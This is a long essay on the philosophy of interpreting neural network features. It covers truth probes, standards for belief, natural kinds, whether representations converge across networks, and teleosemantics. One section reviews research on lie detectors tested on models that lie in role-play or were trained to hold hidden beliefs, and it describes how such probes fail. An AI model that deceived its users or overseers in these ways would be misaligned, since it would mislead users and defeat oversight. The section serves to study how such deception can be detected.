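Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on statements 1 and 2, 1 on statements 3 to 6, and 0 on the last two, and that all eight start out equally probable. Its strengths are:

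| Proposition | Strength |
|---|---|
| True | 0.50 |
| Widely believed | 0.50 |
| Phrased like an encyclopedia | 0 |
| True and widely believed | 0.62 |
| True or widely believed | 0.73 |

The ranking rules out style but puts the disjunction first. Strengths depend on which inputs the interpreter includes and the starting probability of each. Strengths describe a neuron with several meanings better than a single word can, but they don't show which of its responses are errors.

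Some rival labels are hard to tell apart with any set of labelled statements. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, which leaves out most claims about morality, economic policy or the causes of historical events. Well-informed people also accept every statement that a researcher can confidently label "true", so "true" and "accepted by experts" will coincide on almost any labelled dataset.

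### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four standards for a belief-like representation. A representation can meet each standard to different degrees.

Accuracy means the representation is mostly right on subjects the network should know about. We attribute beliefs partly to explain success, and a representation that was usually wrong would explain it poorly. The tests with negated facts show that a probe can be accurate on one dataset without having found a belief.

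A representation is coherent if it gives a statement and its negation opposite values, gives paraphrases the same value, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Researchers can check this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. Such statements also help separate truth from popular belief. A network with no information should assign "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1, whereas neither statement is widely believed.

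Uniformity requires the same method of decoding truth to work for statements about cities, numbers and people. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found evidence against uniformity: the direction that separated true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated statements. They considered the lack of a single truth feature as one explanation. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A network could track truth differently for every subject, but an interpreter who didn't know the pattern couldn't read its beliefs about a new subject.

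A network uses a representation if it relies on that representation to produce its output, as a person relies on a belief. A probe can extract accurate answers from a representation that the network doesn't use in this way. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an uncle whose predictions about share prices are always wrong. You could forecast prices by reversing his predictions, but your forecasts wouldn't be his beliefs.

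Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and observing what the model does. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the belief. Such tests are harder for belief than for grammar, where changing "singular" to "plural" should simply change the verb, because an honest speaker and a liar can use the same true belief to say different things.

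The label "widely believed" could still do fairly well on all four standards. Most widely believed statements about everyday matters are true, and information about what people believe would help a network trained to predict human writing. The standards exclude many poor candidates, but the interpreter still has to test each remaining rival directly.

### Lie detectors in role-play

More recent work has mostly found new ways for truth probes to fail. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing probing methods rest on three flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two possible outputs. A probe limited to "true" and "false" must output one of them even if the network has no information about the statement.

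In role-play, a model's usual beliefs can differ from those of its character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play 15 characters who deny established facts, including a flat-earther, a wizard from *Harry Potter* and a Ptolemaic astronomer. They collected 8,916 answers, half from the characters and half from the ordinary assistant, and tested eight existing probes on them.

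In the basic dataset, every false answer came after an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. The researchers therefore also placed the assistant's true answers after the same instruction. Many probes failed, especially in this second test. To find out what the probes were tracking, the researchers built three datasets in which truth conflicts with another property:

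- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model becomes more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- **The character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as "7 × 6 = 13", but has no instruction to say so.
- **Compliance.** The model has to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

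Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The researchers' own linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. This is evidence that better training data can rule out particular rival labels. But the role-play dataset includes only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so it can't separate what is true from what the assistant normally says.

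A probe's failures are also hard to interpret without independent evidence of what the model believes. Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that many such models don't demonstrably believe the opposite of what they say, so a probe that reports no lie may be right. Cooney built 13 models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks.

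The study tested two activation probes, a detector based on output probabilities, and a judge that read the models' reasoning. When models from a set of 31 lied because a prompt told them to or gave them a motive, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, the probes and the output-probability detector did much worse. Only the judge remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

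### Why the possibility of error matters

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises them, the pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

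The first two criteria resemble Freiesleben's coactivation and functional role. The third separates representation from correlation, because a state that only carries information can't be wrong. For example, one brain area responds to both faces and face-like sockets, and its response to the sockets is an error only if the area represents faces.

A cat detector can be wrong if later parts of the network use its activity as a sign of a cat. Suppose the detector is active for both cats and cat-shaped shadows, and the later parts predict fur and whiskers each time. The label "cat" explains why these predictions are right for cats and wrong for shadows. "Cat or cat-shaped shadow" fits the detector's activity better, but it doesn't explain why the network predicts fur for a shadow. If the later parts predicted only features that cats and cat-shaped shadows share, such as a four-legged outline,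 the wider label would be better.

*Representation in large language models* accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects the third, which concerns misrepresentation. A mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success in a particular domain, so misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain failure. For example, a mouse that mistook every fox for a cat would still run from foxes. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the third criterion redundant for truth, since anything that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong value. Both objections count against treating misrepresentation as a separate test, but a label still has to imply which responses would be errors. Otherwise it can't be distinguished from a list of everything the part responds to.

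Suppose a direction thought to represent truth is highly active on "The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon". This activity is a mistake if the direction represents truth, but correct if it represents popular belief. To test which label fits better, an interpreter could give the model the width of the wall, the distance to the Moon and the limits of human eyesight, and add that most people still believe the claim. If the direction's activity fell, "true" would fit better than "widely believed". The prompt should not say that the claim is false, because the direction might then be responding only to what the prompt asserts. Some philosophers would instead determine what a state represents from its selection history, meaning the past effects that caused a process such as evolution or training to keep it.

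### Concepts or stand-ins for concepts

Even if "cat" is a better label than its rivals, the network may not have the concept of a cat. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, claims that networks have functional concept proxies instead. These are substructures that sometimes give a network the abilities that concepts give people, but they also fail in ways that show they are only substitutes.

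Boge uses a modest account of concepts to avoid ruling networks out by definition. On this account, concepts are fairly stable representations that experience can revise. They explain how people and animals succeed or fail at tasks such as recognition and inference. They can also be recombined. For example, a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat plausibly has separate concepts of the individual and the two roles.

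Newen and Bartels give a related account in which having a concept also requires having contrasting concepts. To have the concept of red, for example, an animal needs a concept of another colour and concepts of at least two contrasting properties of a different type, such as shapes. Their main example is Alex, a parrot that could tell whether two objects were the same in colour or shape, even if it had never seen them before.

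Boge has two main reasons for denying that networks have concepts. First, networks make kinds of mistakes that people with the concept don't usually make. Second, the notion of a mental representation may have some connection with consciousness. For example, a person may reach a conclusion about triangles by picturing one, without being able to put all the reasoning into words, and the conscious image is then part of the explanation. Boge sees little evidence of consciousness in present systems.

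The best reply uses Boge's own account, which doesn't mention consciousness. If part of a network is stable, can be revised and combines freely with other parts, it meets the requirements that led us to attribute concepts to dogs and parrots. Also requiring consciousness risks bringing back the exclusion that the modest account was meant to avoid. People make mistakes with concepts they have, so a network's mistakes count against it mainly if they show that the supposed concept doesn't transfer or recombine, and researchers can test this for each network. Lovering and Pavlick took a first step with their reusability test, in which they checked whether a network encodes "horizontal" in the same way for different classes.

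Boge could answer that imagery helps people succeed in cases where a network without it would fail. That is a prediction about what networks can do, and his examples, such as GPT-3 and AlphaFold2, can't settle it for later systems. Until someone tests the prediction, "stand-in for the concept of a cat" is the more cautious label because it gives less assurance about how the network will behave in unfamiliar cases.

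### Choosing the better explanation

A label is usually part of an explanation, such as "the model answered 'no' because its truth direction was inactive". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

- It concerns the network itself, not the larger system around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It traces a chain of causes, step by step, from the input to the output.
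- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

A truth direction that predicts answers without influencing them fails the third condition.

Several valid explanations can still conflict, as they did for the small networks that compute XOR. To choose between them, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use explanatory virtues, the qualities that philosophers of science look for in a good theory. These include accuracy, fruitfulness, and unification. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the evidence already collected, fruitfulness is its success with new evidence, and unification is its ability to connect different observations.

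Simplicity has at least three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. A good explanation should also be hard to vary, so that changing a detail makes it worse. The Greek myth that winter comes when Demeter misses her daughter would work equally well with other gods. The tilt of the Earth's axis is harder to replace, and it also explains why the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

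These virtues can favour different labels. Suppose an interpreter compares "true" with "true and phrased like an encyclopedia" on 100 statements. Each label predicts when a direction will be active, and we assume that each prediction has a 90% chance of being right. "True" is right 90 times and the longer label 94 times. The logarithm of accuracy, in bits, is

- "true": 90 log₂ 0.9 + 10 log₂ 0.1 ≈ −46.9
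- "true and phrased like an encyclopedia": 94 log₂ 0.9 + 6 log₂ 0.1 ≈ −34.2.

The longer label is ahead by 12.7 bits, but it is also more complex. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define how hard an explanation is to vary as the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, and we can compare the labels in the same way. If the interpreter chose the extra condition from a list of 1,000, specifying it takes about 10 bits, so the longer label still scores higher. If the list had 100,000 conditions, specifying it takes about 16.6 bits, so "true" scores higher on the same data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

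The choice of simplicity measure also matters for sparse autoencoders, where simplicity usually means having few active features. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length instead, which avoided unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

Unification could change the result of the comparison. If the direction also affected whether the model detected contradictions and which premises it used in arguments, "true" would connect these findings. Anyone defending the longer label would have to explain why the model stops detecting contradictions when the writing is informal. But unification is not enough by itself. Conspiracy theories connect many facts, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject them mainly because they need so many special assumptions to do it. A complete record of every calculation in the network is perfectly accurate and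 meets all four conditions for validity, but it doesn't simplify anything.

### What more data can settle

More data can decide between labels that make different predictions. If the longer label's lead kept growing at the same rate over 1,000 statements, it would reach 127 bits, far more than the bits needed to state the extra condition using either list. If the lead came from a few unusual statements, it would disappear when the labels were tested on new ones. Interventions can also distinguish a direction the network uses as a sign of truth from one that only correlates with truth.

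Researchers need a different kind of experiment to separate "true" from "accepted by experts", because the people who label the data rely on expert opinion. They could train a small network on texts about an invented world in which the experts are wrong about a claim, but other passages contain enough evidence to work out the truth. The direction's activity on that claim would help to separate the two labels, though the result might not carry over to large models.

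Other disagreements remain even if everyone accepts the same measurements. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it agrees with the character the model is playing. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a false statement can mislead a user whatever produced it. A researcher studying how a model keeps track of a character's opinions could reasonably count the same statement as sincere, and would want a probe that follows the character.

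The balance between simplicity and accuracy also depends partly on what the label is for. "True" may be enough for a general account of how a model answers factual questions. Someone who uses the direction to detect lies needs to know that it stays inactive on true statements in informal language, because the detector would wrongly flag those statements as lies.

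## Natural-kind criteria and the tests they supply

Someone can always invent a rival label that fits all the data an interpreter has collected. Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s with the word "grue". As Khalidi (2023) explains in *Natural Kinds*, a thing examined before some future time t is grue if it is green, and a thing not examined before t is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds not examined before t are blue.

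The date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject the word, because which definitions mention a date depends on which words you start with. Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

Goodman called a predicate projectible if we can safely extend it to new cases, as we can with "green". For Khalidi, a predicate P is projectible relative to another predicate Q if we can legitimately infer from "x is P" that x is also Q. If we know that something is beryllium, we can infer that it melts at 1560 K, but if we know only that it has a mass of one kilogram, we can infer almost nothing else about it. An interpreter who calls a label projectible should therefore say which other properties it predicts.

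In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", Quine linked projectibility to whether things form a kind, as green things do and grue things don't. He explained kinds by similarity, but Buckner's *Transitional Gradation in the Mind* quotes Quine's worry that similarity is of "dubious scientific standing". Any two things are similar in some respect. For example, some elements share the property of having names that start with "b". Later philosophers therefore mostly talk about shared properties instead, and ask why certain properties keep occurring together.

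### Five accounts of kinds

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived the idea that natural kinds have essences. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Most of us would say this liquid isn't water, and Putnam concluded that water's composition makes it water. Khalidi sets out a strict form of essentialism, in which a kind's essential properties are necessary and sufficient for membership, belong to the kind in every possible world, don't depend on anything outside the members, and concern their microscopic structure. Electrons fit this well, since anything with the right mass, charge and spin is an electron.

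Most other scientific categories don't fit essentialism. Biologists know of no set of properties that all and only the members of a fruit fly species share, except perhaps their descent, which is a relation to other flies. Khalidi also finds that claims about possible worlds make no difference to research. A physicist gets the same answer by asking what would happen if protons had negative charge as by asking what would happen if there were a different particle just like a proton but with negative charge. Essentialism also doesn't explain why a kind's properties occur together.

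Boyd's property-cluster account doesn't require a kind to have an essence. Members of a kind have many of a set of properties, and a causal mechanism keeps those properties together. In a cell, for example, the nucleus, the mitochondria and other parts regulate one another, which lets the cell grow, reproduce and respond to stimuli. Induction from the cells we have examined works because the same mechanism operates in other cells.

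The main objection is that some kinds have no such mechanism, and others have several. As far as physicists know, nothing inside an electron holds its mass and charge together. Sex depends mainly on chromosomes in humans but on temperature in many reptiles, yet biologists generalise about males and females across both. In his last paper on the subject, Boyd accepted that not every natural kind fits the property-cluster account.

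Matthew Slater also treats natural kinds as clusters of properties, but he doesn't require a mechanism that holds the properties together. They only have to occur together reliably enough that scientists can infer some from others. His account covers electrons, and it lets researchers use a category before they know what causes the clustering. The philosopher Lemeire objects that clustering may be enough for prediction but not for explanation. If two properties always occur together, we still don't know whether one causes the other or something else causes both.

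Khalidi takes a position between Boyd's and Slater's. His book *Cognitive Kinds* describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks". A kind is a property, or a group of properties, that causes many others in a recurring pattern. The pattern may be a mechanism, a chain or a loop. Critics say this lets in too many kinds. Khalidi accepts that there are a great many, and that they can nest or cut across each other, but he doesn't think this makes any of them less real. The account also can't explain why an electron's mass, charge and spin occur together. He replies that these properties still cause the electron's other properties, and that causal explanation may have to stop somewhere.

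Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon think requiring a cause is too narrow, because some scientists classify successfully without looking for one. Their main example is a method microbiologists use to sort bacteria into stable groups by several measured characteristics. They propose assessing the whole classificatory programme, which consists of its sorting rules, the aims behind them and the resulting classification. A good programme is coherent and testable, and keeps leading to new findings. Lemeire replies that even scientists who use the bacterial method call it pragmatic and arbitrary, so it may be useful without revealing any kinds.

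### Four tests

Interpreters can use these accounts without choosing between them. For example, four tests can help show whether all the network states in which the "legal text" direction is highly active belong together in one category.

A category passes the *transfer* test if regularities found in one sample of the states also hold in another. On every account, kinds should have this property, which is called projectibility. The regularities must concern properties that the interpreter didn't use to define the category. If psychologists defined intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, high scorers would be intelligent by definition, no matter what was on the test.

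Slater's account depends on the properties clustering even when researchers group the states without using the label. To test this, a researcher measures many properties of many states, lets an algorithm group the states, and only then checks whether any group matches the category.

The mechanism criterion requires an explanation of why a kind's properties occur together. Boyd requires this to be a mechanism, while Khalidi would accept other causal patterns. In a network, a researcher can test a supposed cause by intervening on it and checking whether all the properties change together. An essentialist would also require a structure that all of the category's states share and no other states have. Few categories are likely to meet that standard, since Hu and colleagues found that even elementary word meanings rarely correspond to a single unit.

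The test for recurrence is whether a category appears in other networks. Khalidi's kinds are causal patterns that recur, unlike the Andromeda Galaxy or the French Revolution, which each exist or happen only once. Training a second dictionary on the same network doesn't test recurrence, because it only checks whether the method gives the same result twice. A category that exists in only one network can still support predictions about that network, but not about others.

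Ereshefsky and Reydon's account gives researchers a reason to keep applying the same four measurements as they take up new tasks, because a good category should keep leading to successful predictions. It also requires them to say what the category is for, but it doesn't add a fifth measurement.

### A candidate and a gerrymandered control

Comparing a candidate category with a deliberately bad one, the control, makes the results of these tests easier to interpret. For example, the candidate might contain all states in which a model's "legal text" direction is highly active. The control would contain the same states for English text, but for French text it would contain the states in which a "recipe" direction is highly active. An interpreter who has studied only English text couldn't tell the two categories apart, just as nobody can yet tell green emeralds from grue ones.

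The data contain 10,000 states, half from English and half from French text. In each language, 500 states are legal and 500 others are recipe states, so the candidate and the control each have 1,000 members. One property the researcher measures is how often the model predicts a reference to a statute.

| Test | Measurement | Candidate | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Statute references in English, then French | 80%, 76% | 80%, 2% |
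| Clustering | Overlap with the best-matching cluster | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Mechanism | Drop after ablating the legal direction, in English, then French | 50 points, 48 points | 50 points, 0 points |
| Recurrence | Conductance in a second network | 0.10 | 0.55 |

For clustering, suppose an algorithm without access to the labels finds a group of 950 states, of which 900 are legal, half in each language. The group's intersection over union with the candidate is 900/(1,000 + 950 − 900) ≈ 0.86. Only the 450 English legal states in the group belong to the control, so its intersection over union with the control is 450/(1,000 + 950 − 450) = 0.30. A similar group of recipe states would match the control no better.

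Conductance measures how well a set is separated from everything else. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) links each item to its nearest neighbours and calculates the share of a set's links that lead outside it, so a lower value means better separation. In the invented second network, 90% of a legal state's links go to other legal states, half of them in each language, and the same holds for recipe states, so the candidate's conductance is 0.10. From the control's English legal states, 45% of the links lead to French legal states, which are outside the control, and another 10% lead to states that are neither legal nor recipe. The corresponding percentages are the same for its French recipe states, so the control's conductance is 0.55. For 1,000 states chosen at random from the 10,000, conductance would be about 0.90.

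The control fails only because the researcher included French. With English text alone, the two categories would have scored the same on all four tests, and a control that switched to recipes in Finnish would still pass. Khalidi suspects that Goodman's puzzle has no satisfactory solution, and these tests don't provide one. They can rule out a gerrymandered category only if someone has included the kind of text on which it differs from the original category.

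A better control would be a plausible, closely related concept, such as "formal text". States in which a "formal text" direction is active might also transfer, cluster, share a cause and recur. If they did, both categories could be kinds, since Khalidi allows kinds to overlap, and the tests wouldn't show which name fits a particular direction. Choosing between the names would still require passages that only one of them fits.

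### Whether different networks converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that such recurrence is widespread. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as described in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026), holds that networks trained on different kinds of data become more alike as they grow, which suggests that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. For example, a language model trained only on text and a vision model trained only on pictures would come to treat the same things as similar.

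*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates several easily confused claims: that different networks share some structure, that the shared structure is growing, that it represents the world accurately, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. Huh and colleagues gave reasons to expect networks to converge. For example, fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, and larger networks are more likely to find one of them.

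Much of the evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. Researchers give two networks the same N items, such as pictures to one and their captions to the other. For each item i, they find the k items whose activations are closest in the first network, Aₖ(i), and in the second, Bₖ(i). The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

m = (1/N) Σ |Aₖ(i) ∩ Bₖ(i)| / k

If the networks share three of a contract's ten nearest neighbours, the contract contributes 0.3. With k neighbours among N items, unrelated networks would share k/(N − 1) of their neighbours on average, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items.

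Other measures gave weaker results from the start. One of them, centered kernel alignment, compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues' own remark that it showed "a very weak trend of alignment", even between models of the same modality. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) adds that most of the evidence is observational and coarse, and that alignment is limited where fine differences in context matter.

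Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to convergence. If researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, larger models have more chances to score well by luck because they have more layers. A 12-layer and a 24-layer model give 288 pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects by comparing each score with scores for randomly paired inputs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth of similarity with model size largely disappeared on centered kernel alignment and two other global measures, but remained clear on measures of shared neighbours. As models grew, they agreed more on which items are close together, but not on how far apart the items are.

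*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that alignment between language and vision models still grows with capability in newer models, provided the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained models sometimes aligned better than models trained to match images with text. But cross-modal alignment remained well below alignment between models of the same modality.

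Whether two networks share a category therefore depends on how much agreement the researcher demands. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) orders the criteria by strength, where one criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. Agreement about neighbours is a weak criterion, but it is close to what the recurrence test requires, because a category can recur without its members being the same distance apart in both models. However, the existing scores are averages over a whole dataset and cover only a few neighbours per item, so they can't show that both models group together the members of a large, varied category such as "legal text", which includes patents and divorce settlements.

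They also don't show what the shared groups represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection in connection with the disjunction problem, warning that without a way to determine content, we may mistake spurious correlation for representation. For example, two image models could both group cats with cat-shaped shadows, and we couldn't tell from their agreement whether either represents cats.

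### Natural abstractions

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gave another reason to expect convergence, which he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of one part of the world make no difference far away, and whatever does make a difference usually fits into a short summary. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but from a distance, nearly all we need to know is its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth expects people, neural networks and other learners to form roughly the same summaries, because the world itself determines which details matter elsewhere.

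He and David Lorell later made part of this precise. They call a variable Λ a natural latent of several observations X₁, …, Xₙ if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- once we know Λ, the observations are independent of each other
- we could work out Λ just as well after leaving out any one observation.

Wentworth and Lorell consider variables that meet two conditions: the observations are independent given the variable, and the variable can still be approximately recovered when any one observation is left out. For example, when a loaded die is rolled a thousand times, the rolls are independent given its bias, and any 999 of them reveal the bias almost as well as all thousand. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two learners make the same predictions about the observations and each has a variable that meets the conditions, each variable approximately determines the other, so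 the learners have in effect found the same abstraction.

The result supports recurrence only where the conditions hold, and a network trained to predict text may also keep summaries that don't meet them. Because the conditions are statistical, a natural latent would satisfy Slater's account more easily than Khalidi's, which requires a cause. We would expect agreement about nearest neighbours if the hypothesis were true, but such agreement doesn't test either condition. To test them, researchers would have to check whether a network's variable makes the observations independent and whether the variable can be recovered from different subsets of those observations.

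### Clusters found without labels

Gordon and colleagues came closer to testing individual categories. They studied Pythia-14M, a very small language model, without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for. From 13 collections of text, including legal documents, code and scientific articles, they took 780,000 examples of a token y in a context x. They then estimated how each of the model's attention heads would respond if that example became slightly more common in the training data. For a head C, the estimate is

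χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here w is a set of weights sampled near the trained ones, φ(w) is a measurement of the head, ℓ(w) is the model's loss on that example, and L(w) is its average loss. The covariance shows whether the head's behaviour varies with the model's success on that example in particular.

The researchers linked each example to others with similar responses across all heads. An algorithm then searched for groups with low conductance and found 510. Claude Opus 4.5 labeled the groups only after this search, and the researchers checked the labels. In a random sample of 30 groups, most had a single theme that described over 90% of their members.

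The groups seem to reflect what a token does in its context, not just which token it is. An asterisk belongs to one group when it means multiplication and to another when it marks italics, and different letters share a group when they are variables after a multiplication sign. The labels played no part in forming the groups, so these results are direct evidence on clustering.

Gordon and colleagues also propose an explanation based on the many patterns in training text that make a certain token likely after a certain context. They show mathematically that an example's response is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these patterns. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their weights are similar, and so are their responses. But nobody can calculate the patterns exactly, because that would require the full probability distribution of text. The explanation is a good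 candidate for the mechanism test, and researchers could check it further by training models on text with one pattern removed.

To test recurrence, the researchers measured the conductance of the same groups in larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It stayed well below 1 in every model, while random sets scored about 1. Of the 510 groups, 259 (50.8%) also matched a sparse autoencoder feature from Pythia-70M, so a different method applied to a different model recovered some of the same structure.

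The groups recur across model sizes within one family, Pythia. All Pythia models learned from the same text, so the groups could reflect peculiarities of that text, such as its many lists of maths exercises. Running the algorithm afresh on larger models gave only 241 to 358 groups, perhaps because the estimates become noisier. Most of the groups concern grammar, code and notation, so categories such as "truth" or "fear" would need their own tests, ideally in models from different developers.

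### Whether "concept" is itself one kind

Interpreters ask which concept a part of a network represents, which assumes that concepts are the same sort of thing everywhere. In psychology, the philosopher Edouard Machery denies this and recommends giving up the word. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, reconstructs the argument. Psychologists use "concept" for the knowledge about something that people retrieve by default when they categorise and reason. But three different types of knowledge fit that description:

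- A prototype records typical properties, for example that apples are usually red and round. It explains why people recognise typical birds faster than unusual ones.
- An exemplar records a particular case, such as the dog Rex. It explains why people recognise a new dog by its resemblance to one they remember.
- A theory records causes and functions. If a party guest jumps into the pool fully dressed, we conclude that she is drunk because that best explains her behaviour, without comparing her to a typical drunk person.

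The mind also uses prototypes, exemplars and theories differently. Psychologists usually model similarity to a prototype as a simple sum of shared properties. In exemplar models, a very close match to one remembered case can count for more than a moderate match to many. Machery takes a natural kind to be a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of some causal mechanism. In his view, each of the three types meets this definition but the class of concepts as a whole does not, so psychologists have no real question to settle when they argue over whether concepts are really prototypes, exemplars or theories.

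Löhr rejects two of Machery's assumptions. Many psychologists now think that the knowledge people retrieve changes with the context, so concepts needn't be what people retrieve by default. And how quickly people recognise a dog depends on whether the right information is available at the right moment. That depends on how memory connects the information, not on the type of content. Someone may treat tomatoes as vegetables in a supermarket and as fruit in a biology lesson. On reflection, she realises that these beliefs are about the same thing and corrects one of them, whereas she would never connect her beliefs about gold and water in this way. Löhr calls this connection functional integration and thinks it could unite prototypes, exemplars and theories into one kind.

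Löhr argues that Machery hasn't given a good enough reason to abandon the idea that concepts are a natural kind, which seems right, but he doesn't claim to have shown that they are one. He thinks it likely that one mechanism both connects these pieces of knowledge and suppresses some of them in a given context, but he offers no direct evidence for it. Machery doesn't say in his book whether a causal mechanism gives each of his three types its shared properties, although his definition requires one.

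The dispute suggests a gap in current methods for interpreting networks. The reading along a direction, v·a, is a weighted sum, much like similarity to a prototype. A direction labelled "tomato" may therefore capture what is typical of tomatoes but miss the model's memory of particular examples and its ability to reason about how tomatoes grow. An interpreter could test whether these three are functionally integrated by changing one and checking whether the others change consistently. Without such a test, "represents typical features of tomatoes" is a safer label than "represents the concept of a tomato".

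### Gradual learning and arbitrary thresholds

Buckner thinks Machery's argument would also eliminate the categories Machery wants to keep. Psychologists distinguish prototypes from ideal models, which represent the best examples of a category rather than the typical ones. The ideal food for a diet has no calories, for instance, although most diet food has some. In 1985 Lawrence Barsalou found that both typical and ideal features influenced people's judgements in every category he studied. The balance depended partly on experience, and later studies found similar effects among experts on trees, birds and fish. As people practise telling similar things apart, their representations gradually shift from typical towards ideal features, because exaggerating the differences reduces mistakes.

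Prototypes therefore turn into ideal models by small steps. Buckner compares this to a ring of gull populations around the Arctic. Each population can interbreed with its neighbours, but the two at the ends are clearly different and can't interbreed with each other. Any line between species along the ring would be arbitrary, even for someone who knew every fact about the gulls. If psychologists should drop "concept" because concepts aren't similar enough to each other, they should also drop "prototype" and many of their other categories. Buckner takes this as a reason to stop using similarity to decide which categories are legitimate.

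One reply he considers, that borderline cases are rare exceptions we can ignore, fails in psychology because the gradual change explains how a novice becomes an expert. A more promising reply is that a single learning mechanism produces both prototypes and ideal models, so they would share a cause even though they look different. Some computational models support this. But experts also learn in new ways as they improve, so the mechanisms may change gradually too, and then there would be no clear boundary between either the mechanisms or the representations they produce.

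Neural networks also learn in small steps, so the same problem affects many thresholds in interpretability, such as the ones Paulo and Belrose use to match dictionary features and Bau and colleagues use to accept a label. If scores vary continuously across such a threshold, a different threshold would be just as defensible. The interpreter can then report the full range of scores and how the conclusion changes with the threshold. Khalidi's account allows for this, since he accepts that many kinds have vague boundaries and that some things fall between two kinds.

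How serious the problem is depends on how many intermediate cases there are and how much they explain. Researchers can find this out for a network by saving copies of it during training. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on a small language model whose responses to certain patterns were weak at first and then grew quickly. If a category's properties appear together within a short part of training, there are few intermediate states, so a boundary drawn there is much less arbitrary. But if the properties appear one by one over the whole of training, nothing in the network determines when it began to represent the concept.

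## Whether the criteria apply without biology or evolution

Saved copies of a network can show when during training a category's properties came together. Some philosophers give history a larger role, because they believe a state's past determines what it represents, and they usually have evolution in mind. If only evolution can give a state content, a direction in the network labeled "legal text" represents nothing. A separate worry arises because most examples of natural kinds come from chemistry and biology. If natural kinds must exist without human help, the states of a trained network can't form one, however well they meet the criteria of transfer, clustering, mechanism and recurrence.

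### Content from past success

A theory of content has to explain how a state can be wrong, and Baker and colleagues point out that the information a state carries can't explain this by itself. Teleological theories explain it by appealing to functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most supporters of these theories think a part's function is whatever led natural selection to keep parts of that type. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is too damaged to do so. A representation can likewise fail to perform its function, and *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains misrepresentation this way.

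Ruth Millikan, who published one of the first teleosemantic theories in 1984, distinguished the producer of a representation from its consumer, the system that uses it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the distinction to monkeys' calls. Suppose the monkeys that hear a call, its consumers, respond by climbing trees, which protects them from leopards but not from eagles. The call then means that there is a leopard, because climbing helps them survive when there is one. In a network, the consumers of a "legal text" direction are the later layers that use it. On Millikan's approach, the direction represents legal text if their use of it succeeded in the past because the text was legal.

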